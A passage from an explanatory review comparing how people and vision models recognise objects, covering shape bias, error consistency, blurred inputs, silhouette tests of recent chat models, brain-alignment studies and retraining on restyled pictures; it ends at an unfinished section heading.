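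The case also shows that a good record doesn't necessarily rule out the Clever Hans problem. Aldo's record came from weekly exercises in which Wheetley hid the drugs himself, so he knew where Aldo should alert. Harris's lawyers questioned whether there had been enough blind testing, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are, but they raised this too late for the court to consider.

A blind test can also use the wrong materials. *Case Study*, a field evaluation of explosives dogs, followed an incident in which two dogs had failed to react to a real explosive. All seven teams found a bag with the familiar training sample, but only two alerted to a bag with 13 kilograms of the confiscated explosive, and both also alerted to at least one empty bag. *Canine Olfaction*, a review, similarly reports that 87 percent of dogs trained on pure potassium chlorate missed at least one of four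 explosive mixtures that contained it. These dogs had learned the smell of the training material, a narrower category than their handlers intended.

Karpinsky and colleagues tested 56 working explosives-detection teams against a new American certification standard, and none would have passed. The teams performed comparably in more realistic searches, which gives some reason to think that the test predicts work in the field. The researchers attribute the variation between teams to differences in the training materials available to them.

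### Where the comparison with machines fails

Evolution can only modify what an animal's ancestors already had, which is why vertebrates still have a blind spot. Two species may therefore differ because of their history, even where one solution would suit both. A network usually starts from random weights and carries much less history of this kind, so lasting differences between animals are weak evidence for lasting differences between machines and people.

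Similarities between animals are weak evidence too, because many of them may be inherited. Levenson and colleagues note that even pigeons, whose line separated from ours some 300 million years ago, have a visual system with the same broad organisation as ours. Monkeys are much closer relatives, so when they find the same pictures hard as people do, shared ancestry may explain it just as well as the demands of the task. Networks have no such ancestry, though engineers took some ideas for convolutional networks from the visual cortex.

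The similarities between animal and human bodies also help people judge when an animal has become unreliable. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs worked with two different handlers, and three found nothing with the second. The dogs carried their tails lower with that handler and were distracted more often. The more distracted a dog was, the fewer targets it found (a correlation of −0.92). A handler can see that a dog has lost interest, but a network processes an unsuitable image exactly as it does a suitable one, so any warning has to come from its output or from extra checks.

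In other respects a network is much easier to examine. Researchers can record the activity of every unit, alter the fur in 100,000 pictures while keeping the outlines, and repeat the test on a network that learned nothing from the first one. Levenson and colleagues could show each bird only a couple of dozen new images per test session.

Unlike a dog, a network can also be copied exactly, so a test of one copy applies to all of them. One handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted dogs with firearms, which fire the same in anyone's hands. But exact copies also share every mistake. Levenson and colleagues added up the votes of four pigeons on samples the birds had trained on. The combined votes scored a random cancerous sample above a random harmless one 99 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 85 percent for single birds. Combining votes helped because the birds made different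 mistakes. Four copies of one network would all vote the same way, and even networks of different design may add little if their errors overlap as much as those of ResNet-50 and CORnet-S.

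## Have newer models come to recognise objects, and to err, as people do?

Many models newer than ResNet-50 (2015) and CORnet-S (2019) go by shape when shape and texture conflict, and a few do so as consistently as people. Their mistakes have also become more like people's, but by much less, and the newest models' mistakes are not always the most similar.

### The rise in shape bias

Slightly before the better-known experiment with the cat in elephant skin, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested a trained network on silhouettes and other pictures. They concluded in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that such networks don't go by an object's overall shape. In the later experiment, when the four networks answered by either shape or texture, they chose shape only 17 to 43 percent of the time.

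Later models scored much higher on the same kind of image. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open-source CLIP model trained on about two billion captioned pictures, has a shape bias of 0.60. ViT-22B, a 2023 vision transformer with 22 billion weights, reaches 0.87. Imagen, a 2022 program that generates pictures from text, reaches 0.99 when researchers use it to name objects, slightly above the human average of 0.96. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes the average for four- to six-year-olds, 0.88, as the lower bound of human performance, which ViT-22B just misses.

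Max Wolff, Thomas Klein and colleagues list these scores in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, together with each model's error consistency (κ) and accuracy on the model-vs-human benchmark:

| Viewer | Shape bias | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
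| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |

These models differ from the 2019 networks in size, training data and design, so we can't tell from the scores which change raised shape bias. But a stronger preference for shape doesn't necessarily make a model's mistakes more human-like. ViT-22B follows shape far more often than the OpenCLIP model, yet its κ is no higher.

Other comparisons are more favourable to the newer designs. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, from January 2026, reports that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on pictures with text, matched or exceeded human accuracy. They also came closer to the average pattern of human results than convolutional networks did, and CoCa reproduced the most common ordering of results among individual people. Comparing orderings is coarser than measuring κ, which depends on which pictures each viewer gets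 wrong.

### What made Imagen look human?

When Priyank Jaini and colleagues tested Imagen in 2023, it had the most human-like scores of any model, and they suspected that its training was the reason. Most classifiers learn to assign a label to a picture, whereas Imagen learned to remove noise from a picture until it fit a written description. To use Imagen as a classifier, an experimenter adds noise to a photograph, has the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and picks the label that gives the best reconstruction.

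Their explanation interested vision scientists as well as engineers. Some vision scientists think people recognise objects by working upwards from the image, while others think the brain compares the image with its own predictions. If a model had to be able to generate pictures before it made human-like mistakes, that would be slight evidence for the second view.

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen differs in a simpler way, by shrinking every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before judging it, which erases fine detail. The full benchmark pictures are 224 by 224, with about twelve times as many pixels. The researchers tested the effect of shrinking on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which cannot generate pictures, by changing only the pictures it received. When they shrank each picture to Imagen's size and enlarged it again, the model's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.91 and its κ from 0.28 to 0.35. A slight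 blur raised them more, to 0.96 and 0.37. That κ was 0.06 below the average between people, whereas Imagen's κ of 0.31 was 0.12 below it.

So a model doesn't need generative training to make mistakes as human-like as Imagen's, and the small pictures are enough to explain most of Imagen's scores. Jaini and colleagues also raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 0.78 by retraining it on pictures with the kind of noise that Imagen learned from, but a ResNet-101 reaches 0.80 on blurred pictures with no extra training. Generative training may still contribute something, because Wolff and colleagues did not run Imagen on full-sized pictures, and shrinking the pictures left the OpenCLIP model's shape bias 0.08 below Imagen's.

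Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it gives the vision model roughly the information that people had. In 200 milliseconds, people pick up coarse detail better than fine detail. The researchers took a standard model of how sensitive people are to detail of each size, adjusted it for a glimpse of that length, and used it to filter the pictures. This gave a κ of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. They also had an algorithm search for the filter that gave the highest κ, and it found one that keeps mainly coarse detail. That filter reached 0.38, but they fitted and tested it on the same pictures, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

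Blurring also cut the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the human average, and the highest possible κ is greater when two viewers are equally accurate. If the benchmark were a single test, a model with 78 percent accuracy could reach a κ of at most about 0.84 with a person at 72 percent, while a model at 72 percent could reach 1. The closer match in accuracy could explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it, since Imagen was about as close to human accuracy and still had a lower κ.

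Almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tested benefited from some blur. As they blurred the pictures further, shape bias kept rising, but κ usually peaked and then fell. Past that peak, more blur makes a model look more human in its shape bias but less human as measured by κ.

Part of the gap between people and machines on this benchmark thus arises because people only glimpse each picture, while the network gets a sharp copy. But people who use a vision model don't usually blur their photographs first, and on sharp pictures the OpenCLIP model has a shape bias of 0.60, however human it looks on blurred ones. A person who can study a photograph also sees fine detail, so the blur that best matches a glimpse may not suit a longer look. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, partly because lapses of attention cause many of the mistakes that unhurried people make.

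Xu and colleagues found in March 2026 that the strength of distortion affects which network designs err most like people. The benchmark's overall κ therefore also depends on its mix of mild and severe distortions. Changing that mix can move a newer design up or down the ranking, even if the design's behaviour on each picture stays the same.

### Whole shapes and their parts

A model can prefer shape to texture without recognising whole shapes. For example, a viewer who noticed only the trunk in an elephant's silhouette would still answer "elephant". Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested for this with animal silhouettes and altered versions that kept the local features of the outline but disrupted their arrangement. A viewer who relies on the arrangement should do worse on the altered versions, while one who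 relies on the parts should hardly be affected. Baker and Elder concluded that convolutional networks lacked people's sensitivity to the arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues extended this to newer models with their anagram test. The models' scores were only loosely related to their shape bias, so a high shape bias, like that of ViT-22B or Imagen, is weak evidence that a model recognises whole shapes.

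Recognising a broken outline requires joining pieces that don't touch. A single distinctive part helps less than it does with a complete silhouette, because a fragment of a shovel's edge, for example, looks much like a fragment of many other edges. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, test this kind of recognition with objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Their 50 participants first see highly fragmented black-and-white pictures of the objects, and 1,038 networks do an object recognition task with the same categories.

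Outlines also leave out much of what people mean by shape. A mug seen from above has a nearly circular outline, and its depth shows only through inner edges, shading and shadows on its surface. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) compares how people, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers use these cues. It uses 120,000 computer-generated images of objects from many viewpoints, each with its usual texture replaced. For people, the benefit of these cues depends on whether the viewpoint is usual or unusual. The cues affect networks differently, according to the study. A model could therefore match people on silhouettes and still differ from them on photographs of solid objects.

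### Forty-five models and eighty silhouettes

The most favourable results for recent models come from the August 2026 study by Athreya and Malladi, who tested 45 models on four tasks. Their silhouette task uses 80 pictures from the image set used in the original cue-conflict research and the recorded answers of ten people, who saw each silhouette for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories.

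The people were right 71.9 percent of the time. κ between pairs of them averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so there is no single human pattern of mistakes for a model to match. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four reached the human average for κ: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). Athreya and Malladi treat these scores as parity with people, because even Opus 4.6's uncertainty range includes the human average.

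The study also counts how often a model gives the ten people's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Opus 4.6 named 62 of the 80 silhouettes correctly but gave people's most common answer to 65, so it shared at least three of their most common mistakes. The other three models with a high κ also matched people's most common answer more often than the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, named 66 silhouettes correctly but matched people's most common answer on only 57, so it was right on at least nine where that answer was wrong.

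Sonnet 5 is newer than Opus 4.6, which is awkward for the idea that models become more human-like as they improve. The following table gives κ for successive versions of five model lines:

| Model line | κ with people on silhouettes, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.46, 0.54, 0.51 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3.1 | 0.37, 0.48 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.34, 0.48, 0.44 |
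| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33, 0.39 |

The GPT and Gemini lines end somewhat higher than they began, while both Claude lines rise and then fall. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is hard to explain by the change in accuracy. Opus 4.7 named three more silhouettes correctly, which would lower the highest κ it could reach with a typical person from about 0.85 to 0.74, but its actual κ fell by almost half.

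Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because 80 pictures are too few to measure κ precisely. Comparing each model with ten people reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, and each model answered every question only once.

Athreya and Malladi argue that human-likeness depends on how a model is trained, not on its accuracy or size. Accuracy is a poor guide, since SigLIP, a model trained on pictures with text, was more accurate than Opus 4.6 (84 to 78 percent) but had a κ of only 0.365. The claim about size is harder to check, because the companies that make the most human-like models don't disclose how large the models are. Outsiders also don't know what changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from training, size or something else.

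The results also varied by task. Two of the other tasks are to pick the odd one out of three colours or three objects, and the last is to count the colours in a scatterplot. BEiT, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, gave people's most common answer on the silhouettes less often than any other model, but was the best of the 45 at counting colours. The counting task measures skill more than human-likeness, because answers are judged against the true number of colours. People struggle to tell apart more than about 6 to 12 colours, and no family of models showed a similar limit.

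GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5 did well on all four tasks compared with the other models, so behaving like people on one task doesn't prevent a model from doing so on others. But GPT-5.5 had the best score for choosing the odd object, at 56 percent. When researchers repeat the same trials with people, the most common human choice stays the same about 86 percent of the time.

### Two hundred networks and the missing outline

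A month later, a study in the journal iScience seemed to point the other way. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes. Others kept only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no visible outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which preserved the object's inner details but removed its usual outline.

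When only the silhouette was visible, the networks consistently did worse than the people. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. Models trained on pictures with text had more human-like success rates overall than ordinary image networks, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue left.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People could still easily name a cat or a butterfly from its contour. Most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode", a kind of worm. These answers partly describe the crosses, so the networks had detected something that was in the picture. As with the elephant skin, their answers matched the small pattern when it conflicted with the outline.

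Today's models are not fully human-like even though they have learned from enormous numbers of photographs taken by people, according to remarks to the press reported in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026). This counts against the idea that machines pick up human cues simply by learning from people's photographs. It counts less against the narrower idea that captions help, because the models trained with text came closer to people overall.

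### Why the silhouette results seem to conflict

In an August study, 34 of 45 models beat people at recognising silhouettes, while in a September study more than 200 networks fell short of human performance. Both findings can be right, because the models, and probably the human participants, did different tasks in the two studies.

One reason is that 15 of the models in the August study were supplied with example silhouettes. These models turn a picture into a representation but don't answer questions in words, so Athreya and Malladi used the other 80 silhouettes in the set to calculate a typical representation for each category. They then assigned each new silhouette to the category it resembled most. With these examples, ResNet-50 was right on 74 percent of the silhouettes, slightly more than the people. The four networks in the original research had no such examples and averaged 54 percent.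 Of the 34 models that beat people in the August study, nine were supplied with examples.

The chat models, such as Claude and GPT, received only a silhouette and a question, so practice can't explain their success. But the question listed the 16 possible answers, and a list can help a viewer who has barely recognised the shape to choose correctly, as it did for Kim and colleagues' networks. "Crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode" are all ImageNet categories, which suggests that at least some of the networks in the iScience study could choose from all 1,000. Given only the 16 answers, a network could not have answered "chain mail" and might have answered "cat" instead.

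The human scores may also differ because of viewing time. People in the August comparison had only a glimpse of each silhouette, and they got more than a quarter of the pictures wrong. dpa-AFX does not report how long the iScience participants looked, but people with more time would probably make fewer mistakes. A model could therefore outscore people who get only a glimpse but score lower than the same people given more time.

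The choice of models probably matters as well. In the August study, all four models that reached the human average for κ were large commercial chat models. One version of CLIP, a model of the older kind that only produces a representation, came close with 0.453. If the 200 networks in the iScience study were mostly image classifiers and models like CLIP, we could infer little from their results about the best chat models, and someone would have to test those on the outlines filled with crosses.

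The two teams also set different standards. Opus 4.6 reached the human level of consistency on one task, whereas Kato, He and colleagues looked for a network that behaved like people under every condition they tried. Opus 4.6 would probably fail that broader standard too, because when it had to choose the odd object out of three, it agreed with people 40 percent of the time, barely more often than a model that always picked the same position.

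## Do machines' internal representations grow more like human ones?

A model that makes human-like mistakes on silhouettes may still represent them differently from humans, and checking this requires access to its internal activity. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 private, so the evidence comes from networks that anyone can download or train. Two 2025 studies of such networks seem to contradict each other. One found that networks became less like the brain as they got more accurate, and the other that they became more like it as they got larger and trained for longer.

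### More accurate networks, poorer matches

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT). This late stage of the visual system is important for recognising objects. For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses of IT neurons better, so many researchers hoped that progress in engineering would keep producing better models of the brain.

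Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested this hope on three sets of data. The first contained the IT recordings behind the Brain-Score ranking. Up to about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, and at that point they explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond 70 percent, the scores fell as accuracy rose. High accuracy doesn't force this score down as it does κ, because neurons' responses aren't marked right or wrong. The trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so they describe the best case rather than the typical network.

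For the next test, they used recordings from monkeys that looked at different points of the same picture, which let researchers map the parts of the picture that made each neuron respond. They compared these recordings with hundreds of networks from a public library. Of these, 111 (30 percent) recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four, all from a family called EVA, did better. EVA-02, from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The overall trend, however, turned downwards at TResNet, a version of ResNet adapted to run faster on graphics chips.

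The team first described these recordings in a study of 135 networks (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*). The monkeys' neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually appear near faces. In one very accurate network, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background instead. But the recordings covered only 95 neurons, all in patches of IT that respond especially to faces, and each of the two monkeys saw just 14 pictures. That is a narrow basis for conclusions about object recognition in general, although the 2023 study found the same downward trend in three other sets of IT recordings.

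The remaining data were the ClickMe maps, which record the regions people considered important for recognising an object. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial images matched these maps best, capturing about half of the variation in them. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Some vision transformers, for example, relied on backgrounds and watermarks. An attribution map can't show whether a network uses a cat's outline or its fur, but it can show that a network uses a watermark, a cue people ignore, because the watermark lies outside the animal.

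Linsley and colleagues also looked for features that might explain why some networks predicted the neurons better than others. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data predicted the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, they could not explain the differences by any feature they examined, including the number of weights, number of layers, variety of training data and type of design. They suggest that the networks now succeed by using strategies that are hard for biological visual systems to use.

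The ClickMe results support this interpretation better than the neural recordings do. A network's score for predicting neurons can fall even if the network still has the relevant information, because that information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) also ran a controlled experiment on one of Brain-Score's main IT datasets and found that a good proportion of the networks' scores came from the backgrounds of the pictures rather than the objects. If so, the rise in scores before 70 percent and the fall after it are weak evidence of how networks represent the objects themselves.

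### One network at four sizes

The networks in a public model library differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes one more brain-like than another. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, avoided this problem by training their own versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from pictures without labels or captions. They varied the model's size, the amount of training and the type of picture separately.

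They compared the networks with recordings from people. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 photographs of natural scenes in a powerful brain scanner, which shows where activity occurs. Another four had viewed 22,500 pictures while sensors measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, which shows more precisely when it occurs. The main score is the usual correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over many places in the brain:

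| Version of DINOv3 | Number of weights | Average correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The order is statistically reliable, but the differences are tiny. Giant has about 52 times as many weights as Small, yet its correlation is only 0.011 higher. Each step up in size brought a smaller gain than the one before. Judging roughly by the squared correlations, Small explains about 0.9 percent of the variation in brain activity and Giant about 1.1 percent. The average correlations are low partly because they include places in the brain that the networks predict poorly. At the best-predicted place, the correlation for DINOv3 was 0.45.

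Training made a larger difference. In one DINOv3 network, the average correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end, and it reached half of that final score after about 2 percent of the training. The match with early visual areas developed first, while the match with areas at the front of the brain took much longer. This network seems to have been a version with 7 billion weights, which the size comparison leaves out. Its final score was no higher than Small's, although the two averages may not cover the same places in the brain, so it is unclear whether similarity keeps growing in networks larger than Giant.

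Raugel and colleagues also checked whether the network processes images in the same order as the brain. Its early layers best predicted early visual areas and the first responses after a picture appeared, while its later layers best predicted areas further forward in the brain and later responses. This similarity is limited evidence that the two rely on the same cues, because a viewer that relies on fur and one that relies on outlines could both begin with edges and build up to objects.

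To test whether the type of picture matters, the researchers trained three copies of the Large network, each on 10 million images of a different kind: everyday photographs (from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet), satellite images, and microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, both in early visual areas and at the front of the brain.

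This supports the idea that machines partly inherit human ways of seeing from pictures that people took, even without captions. But the satellite and cell networks may have scored lower because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes, which those networks had not been trained on. A network trained on everyday footage that nobody framed would be a better comparison.

### How both results can hold

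Linsley and colleagues compare networks made by many different methods and rank them by accuracy, whereas Raugel and colleagues take one method and vary its scale. Suppose an older method gives a small network with a brain score of 0.50 and a large one with 0.52, while a newer and more accurate method gives 0.40 and 0.42. The larger network is more brain-like within each method, even though the more accurate method produces less brain-like networks. Differences between methods could easily hide a benefit of scale as small as the one in DINOv3.

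Another difference is that Linsley and colleagues' library networks all finished their training on ImageNet labels, even those that first learned in other ways, whereas the DINOv3 networks were trained without labels. Training on labels rewards any cue that helps to tell 1,000 categories apart, including backgrounds. Huh and colleagues found that it also weakened CLIP's match with language models. If training on labels caused the decline, models trained without them might avoid it.

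The brain data also differ. Linsley and colleagues used recordings of neurons in one region of the monkey brain, the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, while Raugel and colleagues used scans of whole human brains, where each measurement pools the activity of many neurons. The larger DINOv3 networks became more similar to the brain mainly in high-level areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and less so in early visual areas. A network could therefore become more like the human brain on average without predicting IT neurons any better.

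Monkeys may also be an imperfect stand-in for people. In the sorting experiments that Wang discusses, monkeys behaved more like networks trained only on images, while people behaved more like networks trained with text. A network that becomes more like people in this respect could therefore become less like monkeys. But the difference between species can't explain the whole disagreement, because the ClickMe maps came from people and the most accurate networks matched those maps less well too.

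The choice of layer can also change the result. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) tests how well researchers can use a network to identify which picture a person saw from their brain signals. Larger networks did not necessarily give better results when researchers used the final layer, but they consistently did when researchers used the best-matching intermediate layer. This doesn't explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues found, because they already used each network's best-fitting layer. It does suggest that the brain-like part of a large network can lie well before the layer that produces its answer, and that later layers may give little weight to the information there.

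Some brain tests are also too easy to distinguish between good models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares a broad range of vision models with scans of people's visual cortex. V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained on video, scored highest, but very different models scored about as well. In almost every region, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so the test can't measure further improvement there. A top score doesn't mean that a model works like a brain, so the paper argues for also comparing the pattern of a model's scores across regions.

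Testing the DINOv3 networks on the monkey recordings and the ClickMe maps would settle much of the disagreement. If the larger versions also matched these better, the decline seen in other networks would probably come from how those networks were designed and trained. If the larger versions matched these less well, they would be growing more similar to the human scans while relying on cues less like those humans use.

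### Is the shared part texture?

Even a rising brain score doesn't show what the brain and the network have in common. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) addresses the same puzzle as Linsley and colleagues, that better object recognition doesn't reliably improve the prediction of brain responses. It proposes that networks align with the brain through shared texture-like representations rather than global form. A texture-like representation captures which features a picture contains but not how they fit together. It would be much the same for a photograph of a cat and a jumble of the same ears, eyes and fur.

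*Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, shows one way to test this. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they looked at pictures. They also made a synthetic version of each picture that kept its texture but lost the arrangement of its parts. They then gave networks both versions and used the networks' activity to predict the recordings. The networks' activity predicted the recordings just as well when they were given the synthetic versions as when they were given the originals, so whatever they represented about the arrangement of the parts did not improve the prediction.

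People nearly always go by shape when shape and texture conflict, yet their brain responses look texture-like. Loke and colleagues cite evidence that human visual cortex does represent objects this way. Brain areas that respond to particular categories can fail to distinguish a photograph from a scrambled version with the same features. Information about the whole shape may arise elsewhere in the brain, or later. It may also be present in the same areas but too faint for scalp electrodes to pick up, in which case the experiment would make the brain seem more texture-like than it is.

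If the texture account is right, a network could predict brain activity well because both the network and the brain carry information that people don't rely on when they name an object. This would explain why brain scores have not risen along with shape bias. ViT-22B, for instance, could go by shape far more often than ResNet-50 without predicting brain activity any better. A high brain score would also be poor evidence that a network will judge the cat with elephant skin as people do.

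Networks may not represent textures as people perceive them either. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlations between a network's features group textures as people do, and whether networks with higher Brain-Scores do this better. Style transfer used the same kind of correlations to put elephant skin on the cat. The networks' groupings did not match human perception, and a high Brain-Score did not guarantee a better match. Brains and networks could therefore both discard the arrangement of parts and still differ in which surfaces they represent as similar.

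### Meaning and appearance

Odd-one-out choices allow a more specific comparison, because researchers can work out which properties of the objects explain the choices. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this for people and for a neural network in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They looked for a limited set of properties, or dimensions, on which each object could be scored, so that objects with similar scores count as alike. A dimension might represent being an animal, for instance, or being round.

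People's choices depended more on meaning, such as what kind of thing an object is, whereas the network's depended more on visual properties such as colour and shape. Given a lemon, a tennis ball and a banana, a person might pick the tennis ball as the odd one out because it isn't food, while a network might pick the banana because it isn't round. Overall agreement between a person and a network can hide this difference, because fruit often looks like other fruit, and both would then make the same choice for different reasons.

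This result concerns how viewers group objects after seeing them, which is not quite the same as which cues they use to recognise them. A person has to recognise a lemon by its look before treating it as food. The main comparison also used VGG-16, one of the four networks from the original cue-conflict experiment, so the study can't show whether newer networks give more weight to meaning.

Martin Hebart, a co-author of that study, has since compared many more models, 162 in all, in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026). He broke down the similarities between objects in these models into dimensions of the same general kind and counted how often each recurred across models. The widely shared dimensions were easier for people to interpret and related more to concepts than those found in only one model. Models with more of the shared dimensions also better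 predicted the responses of monkey IT neurons and human similarity judgments.

The dimensions that the models shared were more human-like than those peculiar to individual models, which counts against the possibility that machines are converging on a common way of seeing that is foreign to us. But none of the factors examined, which were size, performance, design, training data and training method, explained why some dimensions were widely shared. The study therefore supports the idea of a common core but does not show that models acquire more of it as they improve.

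### Pictures that match only for the network

A network can also differ from people in what it ignores. In a 2023 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied this with model metamers, which are metamers made for networks instead of people. Metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a viewer, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow.

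Researchers started with noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer of a neural network as a natural picture. Every later layer computes its activity from that layer, so from there on the network processes the two pictures in nearly the same way and gives them the same label. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the new picture too.

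When the researchers matched activity in a late layer, people often couldn't recognise the picture at all. This happened with networks trained with or without labels, and with sound networks as well as vision networks. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

An adversarial example exploits a network's sensitivity to changes that people barely notice. A metamer shows the opposite problem, in which the network is insensitive to changes that make a picture meaningless to people. A network that passes every test with ordinary photographs could still have this problem, because those tests never include such pictures.

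Metamers that people found hard to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks to recognise. Each network therefore ignores some things that other networks don't, which fits Hebart's finding that the dimensions peculiar to one network are less human-like. A network's scores on standard brain comparisons did little to predict how recognisable its metamers were. Those comparisons use a fixed set of pictures that doesn't include the metamers.

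### An illusion that networks miss

Another way to separate a network's representation from a person's is to use a picture that people misperceive. After someone watches steady motion in one direction, a stationary object can appear slightly displaced in the opposite direction. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used this illusion in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* to investigate how IT represents position. Normally an object appears where it is, so a neuron that signals its position could be following either the image or the perception. Under the illusion the two positions differ, which makes it possible to test which one the neuron follows.

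Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that people perceived the object as shifted, and that position signals in monkeys' IT neurons moved in the same direction. The position signals in the artificial networks continued to follow the object's actual place in the image. Monkey IT therefore resembled human perception in a way that the networks did not, even though such networks can predict many of IT's responses to ordinary pictures.

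A network that processes each picture separately has no record of earlier motion, so it can't show an after-effect, however human-like its cues are within a picture. The networks' failure therefore reveals a difference in how networks and humans use time, and is little evidence about their use of shape and texture. Networks that process video would provide a fairer test of whether machines acquire the illusion as they improve.

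The researchers suggest that machines meant to work with people should include computations of this kind, which depend on what the viewer has just seen. Whether that would help depends on the job. A machine that measures where a part lies on a conveyor belt would work better without the illusion. But a robot that hands tools to someone might need to predict where that person will perceive them to be.

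## Can a machine be trained to use human cues, and what does it gain or lose?

Networks have not reliably come to use human cues as they have improved, so researchers have tried to train them to do so. Some change the training pictures, and others change the error that training reduces or the categories a network has to learn. Such a method can easily raise the score it was designed to raise, so better evidence comes from tests that played no part in the training, especially tests that separate one cue from another.

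### Repainting the training pictures

Geirhos and colleagues were the first to show that a machine can be trained to use human cues, in the same study as the cat with elephant skin. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A cat kept its outline and the arrangement of its parts, but its fur might turn into the brushstrokes of a seascape. The label stayed "cat", so texture no longer predicted the answer. Retraining ResNet-50 on these images raised its shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81.

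The retrained network was right on only 60 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76 percent for a normally trained one. It had never trained on an ordinary photograph, so the lower score doesn't prove that it needed texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on both kinds of picture and then on the ordinary ones alone, it reached 77 percent. But the high shape bias and the high accuracy belong to different networks, so these figures don't show that one network can have both.

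Training on restyled pictures also helped networks recognize objects in noisy or blurred images, and many researchers credited their greater use of shape. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues found no clear correlation between shape bias and this robustness. They concluded that the variety of styles made the networks more robust and that the higher shape bias was a by-product.

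Repainting the training pictures made texture less useful to the retrained network, but it doesn't seem to have taught the network to recognise whole shapes as people do. The network gained little or nothing on Doshi and colleagues' anagram test. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report a similar result for pictures in which parts of a natural scene together form a large hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 9 percent of the time. One trained on restyled pictures named it 14 percent of the time, but its representations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

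### Penalising a network for looking in the wrong place

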